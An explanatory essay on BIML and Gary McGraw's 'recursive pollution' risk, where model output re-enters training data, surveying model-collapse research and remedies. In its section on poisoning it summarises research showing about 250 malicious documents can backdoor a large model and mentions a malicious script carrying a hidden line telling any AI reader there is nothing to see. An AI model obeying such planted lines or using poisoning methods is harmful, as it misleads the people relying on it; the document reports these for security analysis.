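# Recursive pollution: BIML and Gary McGraw on language models trained on generated data

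## How BIML came to rank recursive pollution first

Recursive pollution is a feedback loop in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model produces a wrong statement, and somebody posts it online. Later a company scrapes the web for training data, collects the statement, and trains a new model that repeats it, perhaps adding another error. The name comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small group in Virginia that studies the security of machine learning. In January 2024 BIML listed 81 risks of large language models and ranked recursive pollution first.

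The loop depends on how these models learn. In the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs a huge quantity of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting each next word from the words before. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the right answer. Gary McGraw, BIML's co-founder, told Rik Farrow in an interview for the computing association USENIX that developers needed only an enormous pile of text, so they "scraped the entire internet". This stage trains the model on false sentences in the same way as true ones. In a second stage, fine-tuning, people say which outputs they want.

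Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted a great deal of its output online, and AI companies have kept scraping the web. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, infers that some of the training data for newer models came from older models.

Besides spreading errors, such a loop could gradually remove the rare cases in a distribution, known as its tail. In web text, the tail includes obscure facts, unusual phrasings and minority views. Suppose that one page in 10,000 mentions some fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. A batch of 1,000 generated pages will still miss the fact about nine times in ten, and a new model trained only on a batch that misses it cannot recover it, even though no errors have been introduced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reported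 that tails do disappear in this way. BIML's claim is mainly about errors, and a vanishing tail does not by itself show that errors spread.

McGraw came to the subject from software security, though he had started out in artificial intelligence. He took a double doctorate in computer science and cognitive science under Douglas Hofstadter, with a thesis on how a program could infer a style from a few letters and design the rest of the alphabet to match. He then joined Cigital, where he worked under a 1995 defence research grant on automatically finding a common kind of programming flaw. In 2001 he and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software*. Cigital grew to about 500 people before Synopsys bought it in 2016. In retirement McGraw went back to the machine-learning literature and decided, as he told Farrow, that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security.

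According to BIML's press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), McGraw founded the group in 2019 with Harold Figueroa, a machine-learning researcher; Richie Bonett, an engineer at Verisign; and Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the music-recognition company Shazam. The members meet on Fridays to discuss papers, and they occasionally publish a long report.

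### The nine components

BIML uses architectural risk analysis, a part-by-part review of a system's design to find flaws before anyone attacks it. The argument for this method comes from software security, McGraw's earlier field. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) recall that security people spent years fixing one publicised bug after another, a routine they nicknamed "penetrate and patch", before accepting that bad software was the underlying problem. They saw machine learning heading the same way, with the press covering each new attack while design got little attention.

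BIML took a generic machine-learning system, divided it into nine components and asked what could go wrong in each. It used the neural translation system in Google Translate to show how a real product fits this scheme. The table follows that example and adds the route a mistranslated sentence could take.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Route of a mistranslated sentence |
|---|---|---|
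| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal datasets, Wikipedia articles, news sites | It stands on a public page |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Software pairs sentences in two languages and cuts words into pieces | It goes through, paired with its source sentence |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | It falls into one or the other |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Two linked neural networks, an encoder and a decoder | Training shifts the parameters towards it |
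| 5. Evaluation | An automatic score on the test set | The score may treat it as a correct answer |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences that users want translated | A user types something similar |
| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters | The parameters carry a trace of it |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate service | The service computes a translation |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | The error comes out again |

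The loop closes when somebody publishes the output of component 9 where a scraper will find it, which returns that output to component 1. Publication happens outside the system, no engineer chose it, and no single line of code is at fault, so a search for bugs would probably miss the problem. Evaluation may not help much either. If the training and test sets come from the same scrape, a common error will appear in both, and a model that repeats the error will score higher.

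### Feedback in the 2020 report

In 2020, McGraw and colleagues listed 78 risks, labeling each with its component, a number and a short name. Three of the entries concern feedback. Under [raw:8:looping], a raw data risk, they warn of a "model confounded by subtle feedback loops" and ask what happens if a model's output later returns to the same model as input. Under [input:4:looped input], they describe output that goes into the world and comes back as input, and add that output sometimes gets into training data too. The third entry, [output:7:looped output], mostly refers readers to the second and repeats one of its sentences.

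These three notes are short, and narrower than the claim BIML made four years later. The raw-data entry describes one model and its own output, and doesn't mention other companies' models. None of the three singles out *wrong* output as the problem.

BIML's only example was Google Translate, which is said to have learned in its early days from web pages that it had itself translated. The risk entry says that this "is rumored to have happened", but the control for that entry, a page later, presents it as fact with the words "as once happened to Google Translate". Neither passage cites a source, though several neighbouring entries do.

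There is independent evidence that Google's researchers worried about the loop nine years before BIML wrote about it. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) proposed a hidden statistical mark for machine translations. Translation systems of the time learned from pairs of matching documents in two languages, which software could find on the web. Venugopal and colleagues pointed out that free services such as Google Translate and Bing Translate raised the risk that a machine had written one document in a pair. The watermark reduced translation quality only slightly, and with it a company could recognise collections of its own output, even after light editing, and remove them from the training data. The proposal doesn't show whether Google Translate had in fact damaged itself.

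BIML's control was to look for loops in data streams and avoid them. McGraw and colleagues add that if a system draws on public data and its output also becomes public, loops "may arise without your awareness". They attach no control to the other two feedback entries. The advice to avoid loops is sensible, but a builder who scrapes the web must first tell machine text from human text. A watermark of the 2011 kind helps with this, but it identifies only the company's own output.

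None of the three entries reached the 2020 top ten. Adversarial examples came first: inputs that an attacker alters, often very slightly, so that the system misreads them. McGraw and colleagues gave them that place while remarking that they got a disproportionate share of attention. Second was data poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful training data. The others were:

- manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use
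- attacks through a reused base model
- leaks of confidential training data
- untrustworthy data sources
- results that nobody can reproduce
- overfitting, where a model memorises its training data
- faulty encoding of data
- tampering with output

The entry on untrustworthy data comes nearest to recursive pollution because it deals with the integrity of public sources, but it doesn't mention feedback loops. The list includes both attacks and what McGraw and colleagues call intrinsic design flaws, which well-meaning engineers create by accident. Recursive pollution would have fitted among those flaws. They left it out because they did not think it important enough in 2020, not because they were focused on attackers.

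### First place in 2024

The second report, by McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett, appeared on 24 January 2024. BIML presents it as an adaptation of the original 78 risks to large language models. It lists 81 risks, ten of which BIML picks out as most important.

Recursive pollution is first on the list of ten risks. Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* quotes from the entry, in which BIML says that large language models (LLMs) can be "spectacularly wrong, and confidently so" and calls recursive pollution "a serious threat to LLM integrity". In Duo's summary, bad output goes back into training data that the same model "or others" ingest. Including other models is a change from the raw-data entry of 2020. The loop now runs through the web, which all developers share, so a company could keep all of its own output out of its training data and still take in everyone else's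 mistakes. The claim also now centres on output that is wrong.

Recursive pollution moved up the ranking in large part because BIML's subject changed. The 2020 report covered machine learning in general, including classifiers whose output is a label that people have little reason to post online. A language model produces text that people can publish as it is, and later models train on text from the internet. McGraw made a similar argument in the Farrow interview, saying that models are confidently wrong, their output goes onto the internet, and the next big scrape picks it up. He called any scrape after 2021 "pretty suspect" and pointed to a paper by Shumailov in BIML's bibliography. BIML ranked data debt second, meaning the wrong and useless material already in training sets too large for anyone to check.

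BIML places 23 of the 81 risks in what it calls the black box. These are risks in the foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that others use to build applications. Only the vendor can see or manage them. Typical examples involve where the data came from and how the vendor cleaned it. Vendors make these decisions "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are", McGraw says in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024).

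This takes away the control that BIML had recommended against recursive pollution in 2020. An engineer who builds a product on somebody else's foundation model has no training data stream to check for loops. Choosing a cleaner model is also hard. In the report's summary, quoted in jmason.ie's weblog post *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), BIML complains that users have no useful metrics for comparing foundation models and argues for regulation of how vendors build them.

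### What the ranking measures

BIML ranked recursive pollution first based on expert judgment about design. It openly presents the ranking as opinion, describing the list in its 2024 summary as "what we consider to be the top ten LLM risks" and using the phrase "what we believe" similarly in its 2020 report. The 2020 report gives no probability, cost or score for any entry. McGraw and his colleagues went through the components, then considered the system as a whole and chose the top risks.

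Quantifying the claim would require a figure for each step in the loop: how much of a new scrape is model output, how much of that output is wrong, how much of the wrong output gets past the vendor's filters, and how readily the next model repeats it. Their product matters more than any one of them. Errors multiply if each published error leads, on average, to more than one copy in the next round. Below that rate, each error eventually disappears, although models keep adding new ones. BIML's ranking doesn't show which case applies to the real web.

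BIML could not easily have found out, either. The direct test would be to train two full-sized models, one on clean data and one on polluted data, and compare them. McGraw told Farrow that nobody can afford to build two such models just to compare them, because the pair would cost over a hundred million dollars. But a small group can tell engineers where to look. McGraw made this point in Dark Reading's news report on the 2020 analysis, *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*: "Identifying the risks is more than half the battle." In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), he still named recursive pollution as the most important long-term risk and said that only intent separates pollution from poisoning.

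Adam Shostack, who writes on threat modelling, which is closely related to BIML's method, reviewed the 2020 framework in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed it as an important step but had trouble with its list of 78 risks. Some entries describe things an attacker could do, some things that could go wrong, and others the effects. Entries also overlap, and he could not tell which problems belonged under data confidentiality and which under data storage.

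The feedback entries support Shostack's point about overlap, although he doesn't discuss them. BIML worked component by component, and a feedback loop passes through nearly all the components, so much the same fault appears under three labels. Shostack thought that analyzing data flows as well would have reduced the overlap but added repetition. The totals of 78 and 81 are therefore counts of entries, not of separate dangers, and "first of 81" sounds more exact than it is. Shostack called these problems "challenges, not fatal flaws", and judged the framework more useful as "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". That seems right for the top ten too, since another team could work through the same nine components with equal care and put something else first.

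## How McGraw has argued the case in public

BIML published no figures to support its ranking, so the case for it rests on McGraw's reasons, which he has given mostly in conversation. He discussed the 2024 report with journalists, on podcasts and at NDSS, a security symposium. He also wrote an essay with two co-authors in July 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. He uses "recursive pollution" for two claims: that models learn and spread each other's errors, and that they lose the tail of the distribution. He tends to combine these claims, sometimes within one answer, though they need different evidence.

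### Errors that feed back

McGraw's favourite comparison for errors is guitar feedback. When a guitarist stands too close to the amplifier, the guitar picks up the sound from the speaker and the amplifier makes it louder, until the whole system howls. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), the USENIX conversation with Farrow, he said that neural networks are doing this now and that "the math is bad". He warned Duo that unless people acted soon, there would be too much pollution for anyone ever to control. In May 2026 he told CSO Online that what comes out of a model is "even more wrong" than what went in.

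A guitar howls only if the sound comes back louder than it went out. Farther from the amplifier, the guitar still picks up the speaker, but the sound dies away. McGraw's comparison therefore assumes that errors grow in the loop. BIML's ranking left open whether they do, and McGraw offers no measurement. Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper he recommended to Farrow, did not count how many copies of a false statement there are after three rounds.

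"Even more wrong" also doesn't distinguish between two ways errors can grow. A false statement can become more common without becoming any falser, as when a thousand sites copy the same wrong date. Or each model can add its own mistakes to the ones it copied. A company can search its data for copies of a known error, but it can't find new mistakes this way.

### Rare material that disappears

When Dennis Fisher of the Decipher podcast asked about recursive pollution, McGraw began with a bell curve. In Decipher's *Q&A*, he says that training cuts off the thin ends of the curve while the middle grows, "which is fine unless it's wrong". He says this removes subtle material, such as the things experts argue about in medicine, and that more is lost each time a model trains on model output. He then used the guitar as an easier way to think about the same thing.

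It isn't quite the same thing. For example, suppose the correct daily dose of a drug is 10 mg, and in rare cases the drug takes away a patient's sense of taste.

In one scenario, a chatbot wrongly tells people that the dose is 100 mg. Some of them paste the answer into forums and health articles, the next scrape collects those pages, and the next models give 100 mg more often. The tail is still intact after this error spreads: the old pages about loss of taste are all still there, and the new models still mention it.

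In the other version, chatbots always give the right dose but list only the side effects that most pages mention, nausea and headache. People publish thousands of these short, correct summaries. Pages that mention loss of taste become a much smaller share of the next model's training data, and that model leaves the side effect out. Nobody has written a false sentence, but a doctor whose patient can't taste anything will get no help from the model.

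A fact-checker would catch the wrong dose but pass all the short summaries. Giving the old medical pages more weight in training would probably bring back mention of the side effect, but it would leave the 100 mg pages in the data.

The two processes can work against each other. An error that appears on only a few pages is a rare case, so a model that drops rare cases tends to drop the error too. The narrowing favors the 100 mg dose only after that dose has become common, and by then the correct dose is the rare case. McGraw's "unless it's wrong" covers that situation, but he doesn't explain how an error becomes common. Most likely, one popular chatbot makes the same mistake for a great many people, which a human author with a typo can't do.

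McGraw has lately emphasized the tail of the distribution more. He relaunched his podcast on 2 March 2026 with *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154*, an interview with Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security start-up. On the podcast, McGraw called the effect "beigeification", because the average of everything looks beige. He complained that academics study the collapsed end state and pay little attention to the damage along the way. His complaint seems fair, since a model could forget many side effects and still seem good.

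But McGraw also said that models trained on real data already show the bell-curve effect. Two years earlier he had told Fisher that a model imitating Fisher's novels would write flat ones, which wouldn't require training on generated data either. So some of the blandness comes from ordinary training, and bland output is not by itself evidence of recursive pollution.

Evron thought the problem would solve itself, because with so much money and so many competitors in AI, any developer who ignored it would fall behind. McGraw doubted this, because "mass appeal is much easier if you're beige." He said television bores him, yet millions of people watch it. McGraw's argument is stronger for the tail of the distribution. Developers lose business over faults that customers notice, and few customers will notice when a model omits a side effect they have never heard of. Evron's argument works better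 for errors, at least those that somebody eventually catches. Evron also asked whether a few years of poor models would matter much, given how little of today's technology people use. McGraw conceded that nobody knows, but said this was no reason to hold off using the models.

### The 2021 line and the fenced-off data

McGraw's remark to Farrow that any scrape after 2021 is suspect has a stronger form in print. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024), in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, an essay for Lawfare, write that only those who scraped the internet by 2021 have data free of other models' output. (Dan Geer is a veteran security researcher.)

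"Suspect" is the better word, because no cut-off year separates clean data from polluted data. Nearly all the pages from 2022 predate ChatGPT, but OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to outside developers since 2020, and Venugopal and colleagues were worrying about machine translations on the web in 2011. The amount of generated text did change, but a cut-off year doesn't measure it. The remark would be equally true of a scrape with one per cent model output and a scrape with thirty. An old scrape also lacks recent information, such as anything about a drug that came out in 2023, and still contains the mistakes people made themselves.

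Farrow saw a possible benefit in companies closing off their data. If nothing new gets into the original data, he suggested, "you won't have the recursion". McGraw answered that this "can be good", then turned to who owns the data, saying that the early land grab had already happened.

McGraw calls the control of data by a few owners "data feudalism." The essay compares data to land that a few lords hold and everyone else must work on the lords' terms. According to McGraw and colleagues, the big machine-learning companies shared large amounts of data freely until ChatGPT became popular. Since then, platforms have restricted access, and owners of large collections, such as the New York Times, have demanded payment. McGraw also told Farrow that Elon Musk bought Twitter for its data, but this is his interpretation and he doesn't document it.

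Farrow's suggestion holds for a company that trains only on a closed archive it owns from before generated text became widespread. Restricting access to a live site does much less, because users can still paste chatbot text into X or Reddit. A newcomer without an archive has to scrape today's web, so the old archives become more valuable as the web becomes more polluted. Pollution therefore strengthens the lords' position, but McGraw leaves this link mostly implicit and presents pollution and the lords' power as separate problems.

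Companies with their own data archives may not stay safe from recursive pollution for long either. McGraw and colleagues cite a projection by Pablo Villalobos and others that models will have used all public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. A company that has used up its archive has a strong reason to train on newer, more polluted pages. The essay adds that Wikipedia will probably stay open, but that recursive pollution threatens it too.

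### Pollution and poisoning

In May 2026 BIML asked on the social network Mastodon whether poison or pollution is worse for AI security, and answered that pollution is, "especially when it gets recursive". PulseAugur's *AI security experts debate recursive data pollution vs. poisoning threats* reproduces the answer. BIML gave no argument in the post, only a link to CSO Online's article.

The article supports the claim less than the link suggests. Most of it concerns companies that feed their own documents to AI systems. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO Online that the main problem in such companies is bad hygiene, such as outdated manuals, old drafts and contradictory databases. He calls that pollution rather than poisoning. This is a good reason for a firm to clean up its files before worrying about attackers, but the problem he describes involves no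 feedback loop. McGraw describes the loop only briefly and doesn't compare its damage with what an attacker could do.

McGraw's other statements suggest why BIML might rank pollution higher than poisoning. Poisoning requires someone with a motive to write the documents and get them into a scrape. Anyone who posts a chatbot's answer in good faith can add to pollution, so there is no culprit to catch or deter, and the loop continues without further effort. Poison can enter the same loop, though, because once a poisoned model's answers are on the web, the next scraper picks them up. McGraw doesn't always distinguish between the two terms. He asked Evron about "a particularly dumb human" who poisons a foundation model by accident, which is pollution by his own definition.

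The case against BIML's view is that an attacker can choose how to corrupt a model. CSO Online cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute which found that as few as 250 malicious documents can poison even a large model. The attacker designs all 250 to have the same effect, while accidental errors are scattered over every subject and many of them hardly matter. Document for document, poison is surely worse. The finding also supports BIML a little, because it suggests that a modest number of polluted pages might be enough to corrupt a model if they all contained the same mistake. But the researchers studied deliberate attacks, and honest mistakes may seldom be so consistent.

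Confirmed attacks are scarce too. Lee told CSO Online that most examples are demonstrations. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that his firm had caught real cases of poisoning, and described a malicious script with a hidden line telling any AI that there was nothing to see. That line targets a model reading the script and doesn't alter training data, so it isn't poisoning in BIML's sense. BIML's greater concern about pollution is reasonable in the long term if errors grow as models train on generated data, but if the errors die out, an attacker who plants 250 documents is the bigger problem.

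### What the remedies would reach

Controlling what gets published could break the loop. In Ajao's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, a report on a TechTarget podcast, McGraw says that we need some way of controlling output so that it doesn't get "back out there into the world". That would keep both wrong doses and over-short summaries out of the next scrape. But he was talking about confusion around the 2024 election, and he named no method. It is hard to think of one that would work when so many people copy text out of chat windows.

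Data could also be cleaned later, after it is scraped and before a model is trained on it. When Fisher asked whether it was already too late, McGraw proposed foundation models "that don't have wrongness in there", but immediately added that somebody must decide what is right. He said that would take philosophers and some wars. McGraw and colleagues call cleaning such enormous datasets "perhaps ultimately undoable".

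A drug's dose can at least be checked against an official label. No such reference exists where experts disagree, and a filter against errors can then damage the tail of the distribution by removing rare claims that may be correct. A claim found on three pages but missing from ten thousand others looks much like a mistake. A strict filter might remove both the 100 mg dose and the loss of taste.

The Lawfare essay is more hopeful about small models trained on data that specialists have checked, such as models for medical pathology. Fisher and McGraw discussed narrowly focused models again in Decipher's *Gary McGraw on Data Feudalism*. The question of who decides is easier when one profession chooses its own data. But McGraw also told Farrow that "data puddles don't work", giving the example that every case in Virginia law would be far too little text to build a large language model. He said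 nobody knows how little data would be enough. Most firms therefore take somebody else's foundation model and train it a little further, and Ajao quotes McGraw as saying that this only hides the black-box risks. A pathology model built that way could still retain any wrong doses the foundation model had learned.

McGraw argues for regulation more strongly than for any other remedy. "The only answer is regulation," he says in BIML's press release, and in the abstract of his NDSS talk he describes the 23 black-box risks as "screaming out" for it. The 2024 report offers regulators a suggestion for each of the 23. Dark Reading quotes the report as calling it "folly" to control how people use foundation models without controlling their design.

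McGraw mostly asks for disclosure. He told Farrow it would be like the label on a can of food. If vendors had to list their training data, a buyer could object to finding 4chan, a notoriously foul message board, in it. He dismisses the White House's plan to have hackers attack models at the DEF CON conference, because "you cannot pen test your way to security". He has a point about pollution, since a tester would find a wrong drug dose only by asking about that drug and already knowing the right dose.

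A label listing a model's training sources would affect the loop only indirectly, at the point where the vendor assembles the data. A hospital could turn down a model trained on recent forum posts, and if enough buyers did the same, vendors might change what they train on. Someone tracing the 100 mg dose would know which sources to search. But buyers couldn't tell from an entry such as "web pages, 2025" which pages a machine wrote, and the vendor may not know either. The false pages would stay online, where they could be scraped again, and models already trained on them would keep repeating the dose. Buyers also wouldn't learn from the label that a side effect had become too rare in those sources for a model to pick up.

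## How training on generated data degrades a model

It would take years to watch a side effect fade out of the web, but researchers can run the same loop in a laboratory by training a model, having it write a new dataset, training a second model on that dataset, and repeating. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues did this in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and named the result model collapse (originally "model dementia"). Nature published a revised version in July 2024. McGraw cites this work, which deals mainly with the tail.

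### Three sources of error

In the Nature version, Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three sources:

- **Finite samples.** A model writes only so much text, and something rare may not turn up in it. They consider this the main source.
- **Limited expressiveness.** A model may be unable to represent the data correctly. If the data form two separate humps and the model can only draw a single bell curve, it will put a lot of probability in the gap between them.
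- **Imperfect training.** The procedure that adjusts the parameters has biases of its own, which would remain even with unlimited data and a model large enough to fit it.

Limited expressiveness on its own adds error only in the first generation, because the second model copies the output of a model of its own kind, which it can represent exactly. But sampling error recurs in every generation.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse from late collapse. In early collapse, the model loses the tail of the original distribution, meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little relation to the original data and usually varies much less. They saw late collapse in a small image generator trained on handwritten digits. By the twentieth generation, its pictures looked like a mixture of all the digits.

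### A rare phrase

A fact found on one page in 10,000 will probably be missing from the first batch of 1,000 generated pages. A fact found on one page in 1,000 is more likely to appear, but the batch will still lack it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

A phrase that survives the first round faces a similar risk in the next. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) derived a formula for its chances in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. By that formula, a phrase that starts in one document disappears by the tenth generation about 84% of the time, compared with about 18% for a phrase that starts in ten documents. The number of generations it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. A word with thousands of occurrences should therefore last for thousands of generations, if sampling is the only source of error.

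The same arithmetic applies to false statements. Random sampling doesn't favour common phrases over rare ones, so on average a phrase keeps its share of the documents. But if its share ever falls to zero, it can't return. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop ends with one value everywhere, and that each value's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. So if 1% of documents give the wrong dose of a drug and the rest give the right one, the mistake has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of spreading to every document. This loop reduces variety, but it differs from the guitar feedback McGraw describes because the error doesn't grow on average.

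### A shrinking bell curve

Now suppose the data are numbers, and each model is a bell curve fitted to a sample of M numbers from the previous curve. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the spread because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. Each generation multiplies the expected variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by (M−1)/M. With M = 100, the expected variance is about 61% of the original after 50 generations and less than 1% after 500.

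Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by M−1 instead of M. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected version in their proof, and the variance still goes to zero, even though the correction keeps the expected variance constant. Suppose a quantity either rises or falls by half in each generation, with equal chances. Its average over many runs never changes, yet a run with one rise and one fall ends at 75% of its starting value. Nearly all the runs shrink, while a few grow enormously and keep the average constant.

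Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, simulated the corrected version in SAS's *Fit, simulate, fit*. He began with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 30. After 500 generations, the standard deviation was about 4 in one run and about 10 in another. In the first run, the mean also drifted to less than half its original value, so the final curve was narrow and in the wrong place.

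Larger samples delay this degradation. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, M. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the dataset must grow faster than linearly from one generation to the next to prevent collapse altogether. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no method of fitting the curve can prevent collapse without outside intervention, such as adding real data.

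In the experiment that made model collapse famous, the damage was obvious within nine generations. Sampling error alone should take much longer to ruin a language model, because language models learn from far more than 100 examples.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and continued in this way for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

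They measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 34 means that predicting each token is about as hard as choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34.

In one version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained later generations without any original data. They report a loss of 20 to 28 points, which would put these models at roughly 54 to 62. In the other, they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training and found "only minor degradation of performance". People sometimes quote final scores of 53 and 37 for the two versions, but neither number is in the paper's text. Both are probably readings from its graphs.

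Even the worst of these scores is far better than 115, so the models still learned a good deal about Wikipedia from generated text. According to the 2023 preprint, fine-tuned language models showed only early signs of collapse. However, the experiment is best known for one example that looks much worse.

The prompt was a passage about who designed the towers of English parish churches. The model trained on real articles continued with an 18th-century church in Guernsey "which dates from the late 19th century". The next generation wrote about St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth produced a long list of languages. The ninth described "some of the world's largest populations" of jackrabbits, with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

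This example is poor evidence that mistakes get passed from one model to the next, though one example can't show that they never do. The first continuation already contradicts itself, even though that model was fine-tuned without any generated text. None of the later continuations repeats the claim about Guernsey. They become less relevant and more repetitive, and each contains new mistakes.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score all the text the later models generated. More and more of it was highly predictable, but a growing minority of passages were so strange that the first model would never have written them. They call these passages errors, by which they mean improbable text. Text about blue-tailed jackrabbits would count, but a sentence giving the wrong dose of a drug might not, because it looks just like a sentence giving the right one.

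The collapse may have been fast partly because the researchers generated text with beam search, which kept track of the five most probable continuations and so favoured stock phrases from the start. The calculations above assume random sampling instead. To check whether repetition alone was causing the collapse, the researchers repeated the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled.

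### Correct, but all the same

It is hard to check automatically whether ordinary text is right or wrong, so Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can evaluate. They started with 10,000 true expressions and trained a small model of about 10.6 million parameters from scratch in each of 50 generations. A good model should write varied expressions that are all true.

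The share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first generation and then rose. When each new dataset replaced the old one, every expression was true by the sixth generation. But the expressions also became more alike, and by generation 39 the model was generating the same one repeatedly. When the dataset expanded instead, with a little fresh data in each round, diversity fell by 22% over the 50 generations.

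So errors appeared, and the loop then removed them. But when Briesch and colleagues started the loop from expressions that were all false, it removed the true ones. With an even mixture, they ran it five times for ten generations. Two runs moved towards true expressions, one moved towards false ones, and two stayed balanced. The loop favours whatever is already common, whether or not it is correct, which fits the example of the drug doses. Its removal of errors is therefore weaker evidence against BIML's claim than it first appears.

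It is uncertain how far this carries over to real text, because the model was tiny, its vocabulary had only a handful of symbols, and Briesch and colleagues ran each main configuration just once.

### Larger models and computer code

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, ran the loop on much larger models. They mainly used Llama2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and repeated the tests on three others. In each of ten rounds, the model continued 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, BBC news articles and scientific abstracts, and they fine-tuned it on the results. Half of each training document was still the human-written prompt, which probably weakened the effect. When they used shorter prompts, so that more of each document was generated, the collapse was worse.

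They measured variety by linguistic entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. Entropy fell by about 7.5% over ten rounds. Models fine-tuned only on human text showed no such drop. By the tenth round, the model's continuation of a passage about a Bulgarian church mostly repeated "The church is a".

Gambetta and colleagues also used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending for a passage from four candidates. Accuracy fell by about 23% with the three text collections combined, but by only 1.7% with the scientific abstracts alone. They describe the drop as a loss of common sense. It is a real loss of ability, but HellaSwag doesn't test factual accuracy, because its wrong endings are implausible rather than false. A model could do well on it and still get facts such as drug doses wrong.

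As a remedy, they tried training on the 1,000 documents that the current model predicted least well. This prevented most of the damage without anyone having to label which documents were human-written. Nearly all the selected documents were human-written, so the method worked largely by finding human text. On the open web, it might well keep bizarre falsehoods too, because the model would also predict them poorly.

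Evertz, Risse and colleagues included a case study on code generation in *Chasing Shadows*, a paper at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a coding model with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 samples of Python. For ten generations, they trained each model on code written by the one before. They scored each generation's code with the model trained on real samples, and both the average perplexity and its variance rose.

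Evertz and colleagues warn that such models could introduce subtle bugs or security holes. They may be right, but they didn't run the programs or count the bugs. Perplexity measures how unusual code is, and code with a classic security hole can be very ordinary.

Their result also differs from that of Gambetta and colleagues, whose models became more predictable, though both groups call what they saw model collapse. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues complain that researchers measure collapse in different ways and test it on an inconsistent range of cases. This matters for BIML's claim because evidence of collapse in one of these senses is easily mistaken for evidence that falsehoods spread.

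### Tests that look for false statements

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured factual accuracy directly. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, on mixtures in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the text was generated. After each round they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions. They describe a "confidently wrong" stage, in which the model still answers in the proper format but gets more of the answers wrong. This stage came early when all the text was generated, but only in later rounds when 25% was. Eventually the model stopped following instructions and its accuracy approached chance.

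This is closer to McGraw's warning than anything in the Nature paper. The decline was slow, though. Accuracy on questions about world religions fell by about 0.8 percentage points per generation, and about 15 times more slowly when Keisha and colleagues trained on text about religion instead of general articles. They had no entirely human-written mixture for comparison, so some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting from repeated fine-tuning. The generated text probably did some harm too, since the decline came sooner when there was more of it. But a model can give a wrong answer because it has forgotten the right one, and they don't trace the wrong answers to false statements in the generated text.

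A model can also build on a mistake while it is still writing. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that a model which can't take back a wrong word has to continue from it, and may produce a coherent but false story. Newer models often correct themselves because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but they can still learn the mistake.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a question and gets a reward for correct final answers. The reward makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including false statements. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, training reinforces the remark about Arizona along with the answer.

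Atmakuru and Goyal collected such statements from six open models and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. After the training step that reinforced the false statement, the models chose it more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements the models had produced on questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points. Retracting a statement made almost no difference.

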